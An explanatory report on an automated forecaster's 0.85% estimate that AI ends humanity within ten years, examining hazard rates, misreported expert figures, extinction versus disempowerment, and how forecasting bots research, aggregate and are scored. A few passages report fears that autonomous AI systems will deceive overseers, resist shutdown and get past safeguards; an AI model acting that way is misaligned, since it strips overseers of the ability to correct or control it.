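# The Independent's 0.85% estimate of the chance that AI ends humanity within ten years

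## The Independent's question and the 0.85% answer

In September 2026 a lot of people were asking whether artificial intelligence would end humanity within the next ten years. The Independent, a British online newspaper, took up the question, and so did an automated forecaster. An automated forecaster is software, usually built on the same kind of language model as ChatGPT or Claude, that researches a question and returns a probability. This one examined 41 angles, ran 108 searches and put the chance at about 0.85%, or roughly 1 in 118.

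Software of this kind is recent but no longer unusual. Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) describes most of the leading forecasters as specialised start-up products, with general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind. This report lacks the name and maker of the system The Independent used, the exact wording of the question, the day of publication, and any range, reasons or outside comment that came with the figure.

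The wording is probably the most serious of these gaps. "End humanity" most naturally means extinction. If the question also counted futures where people survive but permanently lose control to machines, the chance of extinction alone would have to be lower than 0.85%. A range would also help. Two forecasters could both give 0.85% as their best estimate, but one whose plausible values run from 0.7% to 1% is making a much bolder claim than one whose values run from 0.05% to 8%.

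The 41 angles and 108 searches, or between two and three searches per angle, measure effort. The number of independent facts found can't be worked out from these counts, because one widely shared interview can turn up in twenty searches, and a long search can still find only thin evidence.

### What 0.85% comes to

A probability of 0.85% is about "1 in 118", since 1 divided by 0.0085 is 117.6. At that probability, the odds are 117 to 1 against AI killing everyone before the autumn of 2036. Such an outcome would be slightly more likely than a fair coin landing heads seven times in a row, which has a 1 in 128 chance.

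The forecast's horizon, the period it covers, is ten years. A probability means little without a horizon, because a 0.85% chance that AI ends humanity would be alarming if it covered the time until next Christmas but reassuring if it covered the time until the year 3000.

To set forecasts with different horizons side by side, people often convert them into yearly rates. The quick way is to divide, which gives 0.085% a year. The exact way uses a hazard rate: the chance per year that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Call it *h* and assume that it stays the same throughout. Humanity gets through one year with probability 1 − *h*, and through all ten with that number multiplied by itself ten times, so

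(1 − *h*)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.0085

and *h* comes out at 0.0853%, about 1 in 1,170 a year. The quick answer and the exact one nearly coincide because the probability is so small. With bigger numbers they drift apart (a 50% chance over ten years means 6.7% a year, where simple division gives 5%).

Spreading the risk evenly over the ten years is a simplification, and hardly anybody who worries about AI thinks the danger is constant. If the hazard started at zero in September 2026 and rose in a straight line as systems grew more capable, the same 0.85% would mean a risk of about 1 in 11,700 in the first year and about 1 in 620 in the tenth. The hazard could also rise and then fall if methods for controlling AI catch up. The ten-year total is compatible with all of these paths, so "1 in 1,170 a year" is an average and can't be used as the risk for any particular year.

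### The resignation and the 10% figure

The numbers in the news that month were much larger. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. He had spent three years working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model, first at Anthropic's rival OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a thread on X he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". In other parts of the thread, quoted by TechSpot, he wrote that "No other human activity poses this level of danger" and accused both companies of racing towards "self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human ability and keeps making itself better.

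According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the resignation letter from Coxon, a researcher few outsiders had heard of, carried weight because Evan Hubinger publicly backed it. Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. He agreed that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. By 9 September, Coxon's post had drawn more than 110 million views. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or an odd kind of marketing. Axios thought neither explanation was needed, because prominent figures in the field had given similar odds for years.

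The two statements differ in almost every respect, though they are easy to confuse. Coxon reported what other people believe, used the word "could", named a date and gave no probability. Hubinger spoke for himself and gave a probability over a longer period. Holyrood's *Researchers warn AI ‘could kill us all’* (2026) reported that he also called the current risk "low" and said he was worried about systems that might come to improve themselves, a qualification that few headlines had room for.

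The estimate by Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, is a good comparison for The Independent's because the two match more closely than estimates on this subject usually do. Both concern AI, run for about ten years from September 2026, and cover the end of the human species, at least on the natural reading of The Independent's question. Hubinger put the chance at "more than" 10%. A 10% chance is 9 to 1 against, or about 1 in 95 a year if the hazard stays level. The automated forecaster's estimate was 0.85%, so Hubinger's is at least about twelve times higher. No difference in definitions obviously explains the gap.

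One possible explanation is that they were using the number differently. Axios observed that inside an AI company a 10% figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas outsiders hear it as they would if Boeing's head of safety gave those odds for the next generation of aircraft. That may be partly right, but Hubinger attached a date and an event to the number, which he wouldn't need to do if it were only shorthand, so it seems fairer to take him at his word.

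### How "within the next decade" became "by 2030"

The match between the two horizons is easy to miss because much of the coverage changed Hubinger's date, partly because "decade" is used in two ways. "The end of the decade" means around 2030, while "the next decade", said in September 2026, means the ten years ending in 2036. Coxon's and Hubinger's posts both use the word, but in different senses.

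The clearest example is in Shendruk (2026), *Stop trusting the extinction math*, which was written to make readers more careful with such numbers. It quotes Hubinger's post word for word, including the ten-year horizon, but a few lines later restates it as the "greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us by 2030". Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, on a small site called Auton AI News, attributed the 10%-by-2030 claim to Coxon, who had given no percentage, though the bullet points on the same page keep the two men's statements separate. By 21 September the claim had reached the opinion pages of a national newspaper, in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026). The rest of the headline was a question about whether to bother with a pension, and the summary beneath it put the odds of humans still existing by 2030 at "almost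 90 per cent".

Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, made the reverse mistake and gave Coxon the ten-year horizon that belonged to Hubinger. Holyrood, a Scottish politics magazine, used both dates in one story, with "by the end of the decade" in the headline and "in the next decade" in the opening sentence. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* gives no date in its headline. Forlini (2026), in Fortune's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, did better, attributing the 2030 date to Coxon and attaching no percentage to it in the headline.

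The change of date changes the claim a good deal. If the 10% is exact and the risk is constant over time, 10% over ten years is about 1.05% a year. The same 10% between September 2026 and the end of 2030 is about 2.4% a year, which would add up to 22% by September 2036 if it continued. A reader who compared that higher yearly rate with The Independent's would find it twenty-eight times as large, when the correct ratio is about twelve.

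A 10% risk over ten years, at a constant annual rate, implies a risk of about 4.4% by the end of 2030. Hubinger's remark that the current risk is low suggests a hazard that starts near zero and grows, which would make the figure smaller. If the hazard rises in a straight line, the risk by the end of 2030 is about 1.9%. So if The Irish Times based its "almost 90 per cent" chance of survival on Hubinger's estimate, the figure should have been about 96% to 98%. Those are still appalling odds for the survival of the species over four years.

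A deadline for extinction also combines several separate claims. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, distinguishes a forecast of dangerous abilities by 2030 from a forecast that, by the same year, somebody will deploy them, they will defeat the safeguards and they will then eliminate humanity. Each step needs its own argument. He also warns that guessing a probability for each step and multiplying them can mislead, because the steps may depend on one another.

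An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to each of three steps: AI becomes able to kill everyone, it gets past the safeguards, and it goes through with it. If the steps are unrelated, the total chance is 0.8%. But a system capable enough for the first step is presumably also better than average at getting past safeguards. If the first step raises the chance of each later one to 60%, the total is 7.2%. The first result is close to The Independent's figure and the second is not far from Hubinger's, though they differ only in how the forecaster assumes the steps are related. There is no evidence that this explains the gap between the two real estimates, but it easily could.

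### Extinction, catastrophe and disempowerment

The next question is which event the forecast covers. People who discuss the dangers of AI often use one term, p(doom), for several different outcomes. Informally, it means a person's probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster. Shendruk defines it as the probability of human extinction, while Axios calls "doom" a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe. Two people can therefore quote the same p(doom) and expect quite different futures.

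*Extinction* is the death of all humans, though some studies also count a population below 5,000. *Global catastrophe* is an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Today that would mean more than 800 million deaths, many times the toll of the Second World War, but it could still leave more than seven billion survivors. *Disempowerment* is humanity's permanent loss of control over its own future. People may survive it, and might even live comfortably while AI systems make every important decision and nobody can take back control.

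Anything that kills everyone also kills a tenth of everyone, so the probability of extinction can't be higher than the probability of global catastrophe over the same period, and most people would put it far lower. Disempowerment and global catastrophe, however, can each happen without the other. Axios lists the fear that AI will help people design biological weapons, which could kill a billion people without any machine taking control. It also lists the fear that autonomous systems will deceive their overseers and resist attempts to shut them down, which could end human control without, in itself, killing anyone.

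Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that same week, wrote that building superintelligence without more robust alignment would mean that "we will permanently lose control of it", and that if this happened "most people could die". The first claim is a conditional forecast of something very like disempowerment. The second describes a global catastrophe that could follow, but "most people" is not everyone. The warning is therefore not a prediction of extinction, and it contains no number to compare with 0.85%.

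Even specialists confuse human extinction with other bad outcomes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports this as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports it as a 10% to 25% chance of "a catastrophic outcome". A permanent dictatorship run with AI would surely count as things going really, really badly, but humanity would not be extinct. The institute specialises in forecasting, so its mistake is probably due less to carelessness than to the usual vocabulary, which does little to prevent such confusion.

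Survey questions can combine extinction with other outcomes. For a study published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2025, Katja Grace and colleagues collected predictions from 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023, and Davila Montenegro reports that many gave meaningful probabilities to outcomes "as bad as human extinction". That phrase can include outcomes that people survive. An answer of 10% to such a question could mean 9% for extinction and 1% for the other outcomes, or the reverse, and no later analysis can separate the two.

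The Forecasting Research Institute cites a group of experts who put the chance of an AI-linked catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. A straight line between those points gives a value close to 0.8% for September 2036, almost exactly The Independent's figure. But the experts were judging catastrophe, which includes much besides extinction, so their figure for extinction alone would presumably be well below 0.8%. That would make the automated forecaster more pessimistic than the experts.

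Yearly rates allow a rough comparison of estimates that cover different periods, as long as one remembers the assumption behind them, but they don't help when the estimates are about different events. Getting from catastrophe to extinction requires a conditional probability, the chance that AI kills the rest of humanity given that it has already killed a tenth. Someone who accepts the 0.85% and thinks that half of such catastrophes would end in extinction must put the ten-year chance of an AI catastrophe at 1.7%, or at 17% if they think only one in twenty would.

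## How an automated forecaster turns a question into a probability

Most automated forecasters combine an off-the-shelf language model with a program, called a scaffold or harness, that guides it through a long research process. The scaffold contains the instructions, the search tools and the rules for launching subagents, which are copies of the model that each handle one part of the work. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes this combination as the most successful approach in forecasting tournaments up to that point.

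Alexander (2026) describes using an automated forecaster in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. After some Silicon Valley philanthropists started a project to end respiratory infections, he asked FutureSearch, a start-up's forecaster, for the chance that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had launched three subagents, read 16 websites and begun to investigate whether an air-cleaning standard could work in ordinary homes. After five minutes it returned 7%, with written reasons and 212 cited sources, for $8. A rival system, Preseen, gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster, someone with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, gave 5% to 10%. The agreement is encouraging, but all three could be wrong, and nobody can check before 2040.

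### Fixing the question

To become a forecasting question, "Will AI end humanity?" needs a deadline, a definition of the event and a resolution rule, which states what evidence will count as a yes and who decides. Alexander replaced "will the project succeed?" with "will colds halve by 2040?" for this reason, but the superforecaster still found an ambiguity that could move her answer between 5% and 10%.

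A question's resolution rule can change the forecast even among people who agree about the world. One of FutureSearch's reasons for 7% was that the United States has no routine national count of colds, so a real halving might be impossible to demonstrate. That lowers the chance of a verified halving but not of the halving itself. A question about extinction that resolves yes "when reliable sources report that no humans survive" has a probability of zero, because nobody would be left to write the report. A sensible forecaster would ignore the rule and estimate the chance of extinction, but software that applies rules literally might answer zero.

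The answer format also affects the probability a forecaster gives. In Opper's *Chance AI ends humanity*, a web page from an AI company, six language models chose among eight preset answers. Five picked 10% and one picked 25%. The three lowest options were 0%, 3% and 10%, so a model that estimated 0.85% could not have given that answer.

FutureSearch has published a notebook, a runnable program with commentary, that also limits the precision of its forecasts, though less severely. It compares the system's forecasts with prices on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. Each forecasting model must return a whole-number percentage, and the program converts the final figure to a whole number as well. The notebook therefore could not produce 0.85%, so The Independent's forecaster must have used a finer scale. The notebook also skips any question that the market prices below 3% or above 97%,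 which would rule out most questions about the end of the world.

Some systems give a probability even when the question makes no sense. Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) admitted in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* that their bot, FiveThirtyNine, had no way to reject an invalid query. A precise percentage therefore doesn't show that the question was well defined.

### Sub-questions, and what the 41 angles might be

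Once the question is fixed, the system splits it into smaller research tasks. In FutureSearch's notebook, one agent first establishes the current situation. Five more then work in parallel on base rates (how often similar events have happened), the factors most likely to decide the outcome, the views of experts and markets, the strongest case for yes, and the strongest case for no.

A forecaster can also split a question about extinction into a chain of things that must all happen. In FutureSearch's answer about colds, the biology had to work, the products had to reach the market in time, and people had to use them. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives too low a result if the steps are related, as in the earlier three-step example. The forecaster can instead list separate routes to extinction, such as an engineered disease or a war fought by machines, and add their probabilities.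 Five unrelated routes at 0.2% each come to about 1%. However, the total leaves out any route nobody thought of.

Every link in a chain after the first is a conditional forecast, such as the chance that AI escapes control *if* it becomes capable enough. In his November essay on forecasting, Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested automated forecasters on conditional questions about a year earlier and found them significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The models of the time did not seem to have fully grasped the concept. The specialists he spoke to expected gradual improvement but still rated the systems below the best humans. Splitting up a hard question may therefore replace it with several that the software handles less well.

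The Independent's 41 "angles" were most likely research assignments like those FutureSearch gives its six agents, and its 108 "searches" were probably single queries to a search engine. If so, the system used nearly seven times as many assignments as FutureSearch's notebook does. Since one query returns several pages, the 108 searches could have produced more material than the 212 sources behind the forecast about colds.

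This would be thorough by the field's standards. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of 11 analyses by the forecasting site Metaculus, found that prize-winning bots in an autumn 2025 tournament called a language model about 28 times per question, compared with 7 times for other bots.

But an angle might also have been a complete draft forecast from one point of view, with the system merging 41 drafts at the end. The result would then depend heavily on how it merged them. For example, averaging forty drafts of 0% and one of 35% would give about 0.85%.

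### Many pages, few estimates

Good systems search in rounds, using the results of each search to choose the next. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, there is strong evidence that this works better than a single batch of searches. The paper also found that bots with more research sources tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.42. This makes sense for an election or an interest-rate decision, where another source may have a poll or a speech that the others missed. But the web has a huge number of pages about human extinction and very few estimates of its probability.

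In September 2026, Axios, CBS News and McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, all reported Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%. A search engine returns these as three results, but they contain one man's judgment. Older pages also repeat existing estimates. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* reports the survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. Luckbox's *Is AI Exciting New Tech or an Existential Threat?* reports a project in which specialists put the chance of extinction at 3% and trained forecasters put it below 1%. More articles about either study would add nothing to its findings.

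Statistics has a formula for this. If *n* estimates all correlate with one another to the same degree *ρ*, their average is worth as much as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent estimates. Suppose each of the 108 searches had produced one estimate, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two. Together they would be worth about two independent estimates, and no number of further searches could raise that above two. With a correlation of only 0.1 they would be worth about nine. Both correlations are invented, and the real one would be hard to measure, but the formula explains why effort and evidence can come so far apart.

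Repetition can also distort the answer directly. If a forecaster starts at 0.1% and treats Hubinger's statement as a reason to double the odds, counting the statement once raises the estimate to 0.2%. If it mistakes five retellings for five separate experts, it doubles the odds five times and arrives at 3.1%. Repeated reassurance would wrongly lower the estimate in the same way. The forecaster can avoid these errors by tracing each figure to its origin and counting it once.

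The problem will probably get worse. FutureSearch reasonably assigns one agent to look up other forecasters' estimates, but some of those forecasters are now machines that read the same pages. The next system can now find the 0.85% estimate and treat it as an outside opinion.

### Base rates for something that has never happened

Forecasters usually start from a base rate and then adjust it for the specifics of the case. When asked whether Elon Musk's company xAI would have a top-ranked model in 2026, FutureSearch's agent reported that the leader on a popular leaderboard had changed roughly 8 to 12 times in 2024 and 2025. In the Metaculus tournament, 40% of the makers of the top 15 bots reported calculating base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of those in the bottom half of the winners.

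Humans have never gone extinct, but nobody would be around to count if they had, so this record doesn't show that the probability is zero. One way to estimate the probability is to find a wider group of events to which the arrival of superhuman AI might belong, called a reference class, and measure how often disaster followed in that group.

Freitas-Groff tried this with several reference classes in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), an exercise he called rough and non-academic. His ten-year figures cover the first ten years after superhuman AI arrives, so they are not forecasts for the ten years from 2023 or from now.

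| Reference class | Average ten-year risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| Known threats to humanity, such as asteroids and biological attacks | 0.001% |
| Harm from AI systems so far, extrapolated to eight billion deaths | 0.014% |
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | 1.6% |
| Products with major defects | 2.3% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.6% |

The base rate a forecaster starts with depends on what they compare AI to. The lowest, about 1 in 93,000, comes from grouping AI with asteroids, and the highest, about 1 in 28, comes from grouping it with threatening inventions. The highest is more than 3,000 times the lowest.

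Choices within a class matter almost as much, as with the arrival of a more intelligent species. About half of the species of megafauna, the very large animals, died out after humans spread across the world. If humans are the only relevant newcomers, the starting rate is 50%. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven. Averaging the same extinctions across all eight species lowers the rate to 6.25%, and averaging them across all 450 or so species of primate lowers it to 0.11%.

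He then had to use thousands of years of human history to make an estimate for a single decade. If AI transforms the world no faster than a new biological species does, almost none of the damage occurs in the first ten years. If the speed of computation determines the pace, he estimated that about a quarter of the damage occurs in that time.

The class of inventions needs some mathematics, because none of them has killed everyone. Freitas-Groff used a standard statistical starting assumption, a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which treats the unknown extinction rate as most likely to be near 0 or near 1. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimated chance for the next one is

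0.5 / (*n* + 1)

A list of seven inventions gives 6.25%, and a list of 81 gives 0.61%, which is close to the range he reports for the first fifty years. The answer therefore depends mostly on whether inventions such as dynamite and the printing press count as having once seemed threatening. A list of 58 gives 0.85%. There is no reason to think The Independent's forecaster used this method, but its estimate would have been easy to defend if it had.

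One objection is that this turns into what Freitas-Groff calls "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps answering with the comparison it prefers. He replies that some classes are plainly more suitable than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a person must rely on to get a high or a low number. That seems right, though the exercise is more useful for understanding a disagreement than for settling it. He also thought the rates from asteroids and similar threats were probably too low for AI, because it is hard to kill every human by accident, and a system that pursues goals might succeed where an accident would not.

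Forecasters may also need a base rate for the speed of AI progress, but rates based on the past have misled them. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. Alexander gives an example from the summer of 2026, when the top forecasters saw only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, that year. If a forecast of extinction depends on when AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous, underestimating progress would make a ten-year figure too low.

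### Where the first number comes from

Once the research is finished, the model reads it and writes out its reasoning and a probability. In most systems, the model relies on its general training for this step. Mantic, another forecasting start-up, has trained a model specifically for this step, as described in Thinking Machines Lab's *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026).

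The agent trains on questions whose answers are now known. It gets a question and a past date, does research, can run calculations, and submits a probability for each possible outcome. The training program scores these probabilities against what happened and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The research tools return only information that was available on the chosen date, because otherwise the agent could look up the result and would learn to search rather than forecast. Mantic keeps its own copy of Wikipedia's entire revision history, which takes up 1.32 terabytes, so that the agent can search the encyclopaedia as it stood on any past day. With outside services, traffic limits would have stretched the training run to about nine years.

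Good questions were scarce. About 848,000 numerical questions had resolved on three large forecasting sites in 2026, but only about 3,900 remained after Mantic removed duplicates and questions about sports, weather, cryptocurrency prices and trivia. So Mantic had language models write 45,000 new ones from the news. One was how many vessels Japan's foreign ministry would report as remaining in the Persian Gulf by 30 June 2026. In *Curating the Future*, a similar project, models got worse when the researchers trained them directly on generated questions, which became useful only after careful selection.

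Mantic scores answers with the log score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who said 70% scores −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it doesn't. Over many questions, the best strategy is to report exactly what one believes, but on any single question a worse forecast can score higher by luck. In Mantic's simulation of 250 outcomes, an overconfident forecast beat a well-judged one 60% of the time but did clearly worse on average, because it lost heavily when it was wrong.

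To reduce the effect of luck, Mantic combines the score from the real outcome with the score the agent's forecast would get on average if a reference forecast were correct. The reference comes from a group of leading models working on the same question. This makes training steadier, but it probably also teaches the agent any biases those models share. None of the 45,000 questions can have ended in human extinction, so an agent trained this way would have to apply what it had learned from questions about shipping and company accounts to extinction.

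Mantic's agent is roughly as accurate as Claude Fable 5.2 on a medium setting and costs a fifteenth as much. The company used it to make 100,000 forecasts about large American firms under 50 economic and political scenarios.

### Criticism and second drafts

Automated forecasters usually revise their first estimate. FiveThirtyNine's instructions require it to list reasons for and against, weigh them, correct for the negativity and sensationalism of news coverage, give a tentative probability and then check whether it is reasonable. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which a supervisor agent reconciles conflicting forecasts.

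Correcting for sensationalism helps on most subjects, but here it could easily make the forecast worse, because "AI could kill everyone" sounds sensational whether or not it is true. If the software discounts such pages because they are alarming, it will produce a low figure without having found any reason to think the risk is low. Phan and colleagues themselves warned that forecasting can lead people to neglect tail risks, the unlikely but extreme outcomes.

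It is also unclear how well a model can criticize its own work. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one winning bot maker found the model in the final stage bad at being genuinely critical, and that two small Metaculus experiments with multiple "personalities" produced little or no improvement.

Rules for ending the discussion can be too coarse for small probabilities. *Scaffolding vs reinforcement finetuning for AI forecasting* describes a system with three teams, each with a researcher and a forecaster, and an aggregator that stops once the predictions have stayed within 2% of one another for two rounds. That test is sensible for an event with a chance of around 40%, but if the 2% means percentage points, it would count forecasts of 0.05% and 2% as agreement, although one is forty times the other.

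### Combining the drafts

Most good systems produce several forecasts and merge them, as 86% of the winners in the Metaculus tournament did. The three common ways of merging forecasts can give very different answers when the probabilities are very small.

The *mean* is the sum of the forecasts divided by their number. The *median* is the middle forecast when they are sorted by size. The *geometric mean of odds* converts each probability *p* into odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), multiplies the odds together, takes the *n*th root for *n* forecasts, and converts the result back into a probability.

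Suppose three draft forecasts of the chance of extinction are 0.1%, 1% and 10%. Their mean is 3.7% and their median is 1%. The geometric mean of their odds is the cube root of 0.0010 × 0.0101 × 0.1111, or about 0.0104, which corresponds to a probability of about 1.0%.

| Three drafts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 50% | 17% | 1% | 2.1% |
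| 0.0001%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 1% | 0.1% |

The most worried forecaster dominates the mean, which hardly notices whether the least worried one said one in a thousand or one in a million. The geometric mean of odds cares about that difference a great deal, and a single forecast of zero would drag it all the way to zero. Freitas-Groff had to replace his zeros with the next-lowest value for this reason. His averages across all the reference classes show how much is at stake: the ordinary weighted mean of the ten-year risks is 1.04%, and the geometric one is 0.007%, nearly 150 times lower. (The 1.04% is close to The Independent's figure, but it starts from the arrival of superhuman AI. Anyone who thinks it only an even bet that such AI arrives by 2036 would have to cut it at least in half.)

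Which of these rules is best depends on why the drafts differ. The mean makes sense if one of the drafts is right and nobody can tell which. With three equally weighted drafts, a one-in-three chance that the true figure is 10% adds 3.3 percentage points to the mean, which the median leaves out. The median makes more sense if an extreme draft is probably a mistake, such as a misreading of the question, which is common with bots.

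FutureSearch's notebook takes the median of three forecasts, one from Google's Gemini and two from separate runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus. On the xAI question, the forecasts were 62%, 78% and 82%, so the median was 78%, slightly above the mean of 74%. When probabilities are small, the choice of average can change the headline figure. For example, forecasts of 0.05%, 0.5% and 2% would have a mean of exactly 0.85%, a median of 0.5% and a geometric mean of odds of 0.37%. Two of FutureSearch's three forecasts also come from the same model, and all three start from the same research, so they are less independent than three separate forecasts would be.

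After combining forecasts, many systems keep the result between a set minimum and maximum. In the Metaculus tournament, 38% of the winners did this so that one confident mistake could not wipe out a season's gains. If The Independent's system had a minimum, it was no higher than the 0.85% it produced.

Other systems recalibrate, which means correcting new forecasts for a bias found in past ones. If a forecaster's answers have tended to be too close to 50%, its developers can use a fixed rule to move every new answer further from 50%. Platt scaling, a common method, raises the odds to a power and multiplies them by a constant, both chosen to fit questions that have already resolved. With a power of 1.5 and a constant of 1, a forecast of 30% falls modestly to 22%, but a forecast of 4% falls to 0.84%, about a fifth of its original value.

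## What forecasting scores show, and what they cannot show about extinction

Developers use the results of earlier forecasts to choose corrections such as Platt scaling, and anyone deciding whether to trust an automated forecaster has to look at the same results. By the autumn of 2026, the best systems had very good track records, mostly on questions about the following weeks or months. How far those records support a 0.85% chance of extinction within ten years depends on how the scoring works.

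### Two ways to score a forecast

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 when it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 when it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

Suppose an event's true probability is *p* and the forecaster reports *q*. The average Brier score is then

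*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

On the right-hand side, *p*(1 − *p*) depends only on how unpredictable the event is. The other term, (*q* − *p*)², is the penalty for getting the probability wrong. It is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe.

The log score that Mantic uses in training penalizes confident mistakes far more than the Brier score does. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets a log score of minus infinity. The Brier score for the same mistake is 1, which is the worst possible but only four times the score for a 50% forecast.

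Raw scores depend heavily on how hard the questions are. A forecaster can average no better than 0.25 on fair coin tosses but can easily get close to 0 on whether the sun will rise. Organisers therefore compare forecasters on the same questions or adjust for difficulty. Metaculus uses a *peer score*, which for a yes-or-no question is a forecaster's log score minus the average of everyone else's, multiplied by 100.

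### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest in which people and bots compete on the same questions. Metaculus releases new topical questions each week for about four months and offers $5,000 in prizes (Metaculus, 2026). Alexander calls the contest the World Cup of forecasting and says it has about fifty questions a season, on subjects such as an upcoming election in Nepal.

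In the summer of 2026 an AI won the cup for the first time, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported. The winner's name is less certain. Eclibra's Russian-language article *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026) names Mantic as the winner and reports 676 human entrants and about 60 questions. But an AI agent wrote the article, and its headline calls all 676 entrants superforecasters, although the text mentions only that professionals were among them.

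An earlier leaderboard gives another reason for caution. Robert de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reproduces the standings of 20 August, about a week before the next season opened. A bot called laertes was first with 660.6 points, 40 points (about 6%) ahead of the best human, who was second with 620.6. Mantic's bot was fifth with 533.0. Mantic could have made up the 128-point gap to first place if it scored well on the last questions, but its victory, the figure of 676 and the final margin all need better confirmation.

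Beating several hundred people is also less impressive than it sounds, because most entrants answer only a few questions. For the spring 2026 cup, *AI forecasting in 2026* counted 1,130 people but only 54 entrants who forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions. With around 60 questions, the winner has usually been lucky as well as skilled. De Neufville compares such results to exhibition matches. By his count, bots held five of the top ten places at the time, which is stronger evidence because five entrants are rarely all lucky at once. It is slightly weaker than it seems, though, because bots built on the same few language models can be lucky together.

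### Bots against professionals

Metaculus also runs a better-controlled comparison, FutureEval, in which a team of the best bots faces a team of "Pros", people with excellent records on the site. According to Metaculus, the spring 2026 edition had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, all due to resolve between January and May. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question against the Pros in each season, with zero meaning a tie.

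| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots' score against the Pros rose from −20 to −0.26 in a year. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and −0.26 means about 0.3% less.

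It is impossible to tell whether the Pros are still ahead. Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, meaning that two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time. The same figure implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so the bots could be about six points better or worse than the Pros.

The best bots are also much better than the rest. A team of all 274 bots in the summer season scored −12.08, and four of the ten Pros individually beat every bot. The good results therefore apply to The Independent's forecaster only if it performs about as well as the best bots.

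### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

The other main test is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources such as share prices and economic statistics, and half are "market" questions, which come from sites where people bet or forecast. Epoch AI notes that a model can't have memorised the answers in training, because nobody knows them when the questions go out.

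In October 2025, superforecasters were still more accurate than the best language model, GPT-4.5. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and GPT-4.5 had 0.101, where lower is better. If the trend continued in a straight line, models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

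Parity appears to have come a few months early. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system came from Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap like the one between them would turn up by chance 41% of the time. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figures were between 14% and 16%, and researchers usually call a difference real only when the figure is below 5%. As with the Pros, the comparison failed to find a gap, which is weaker evidence than showing that none exists. The institute wrote that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

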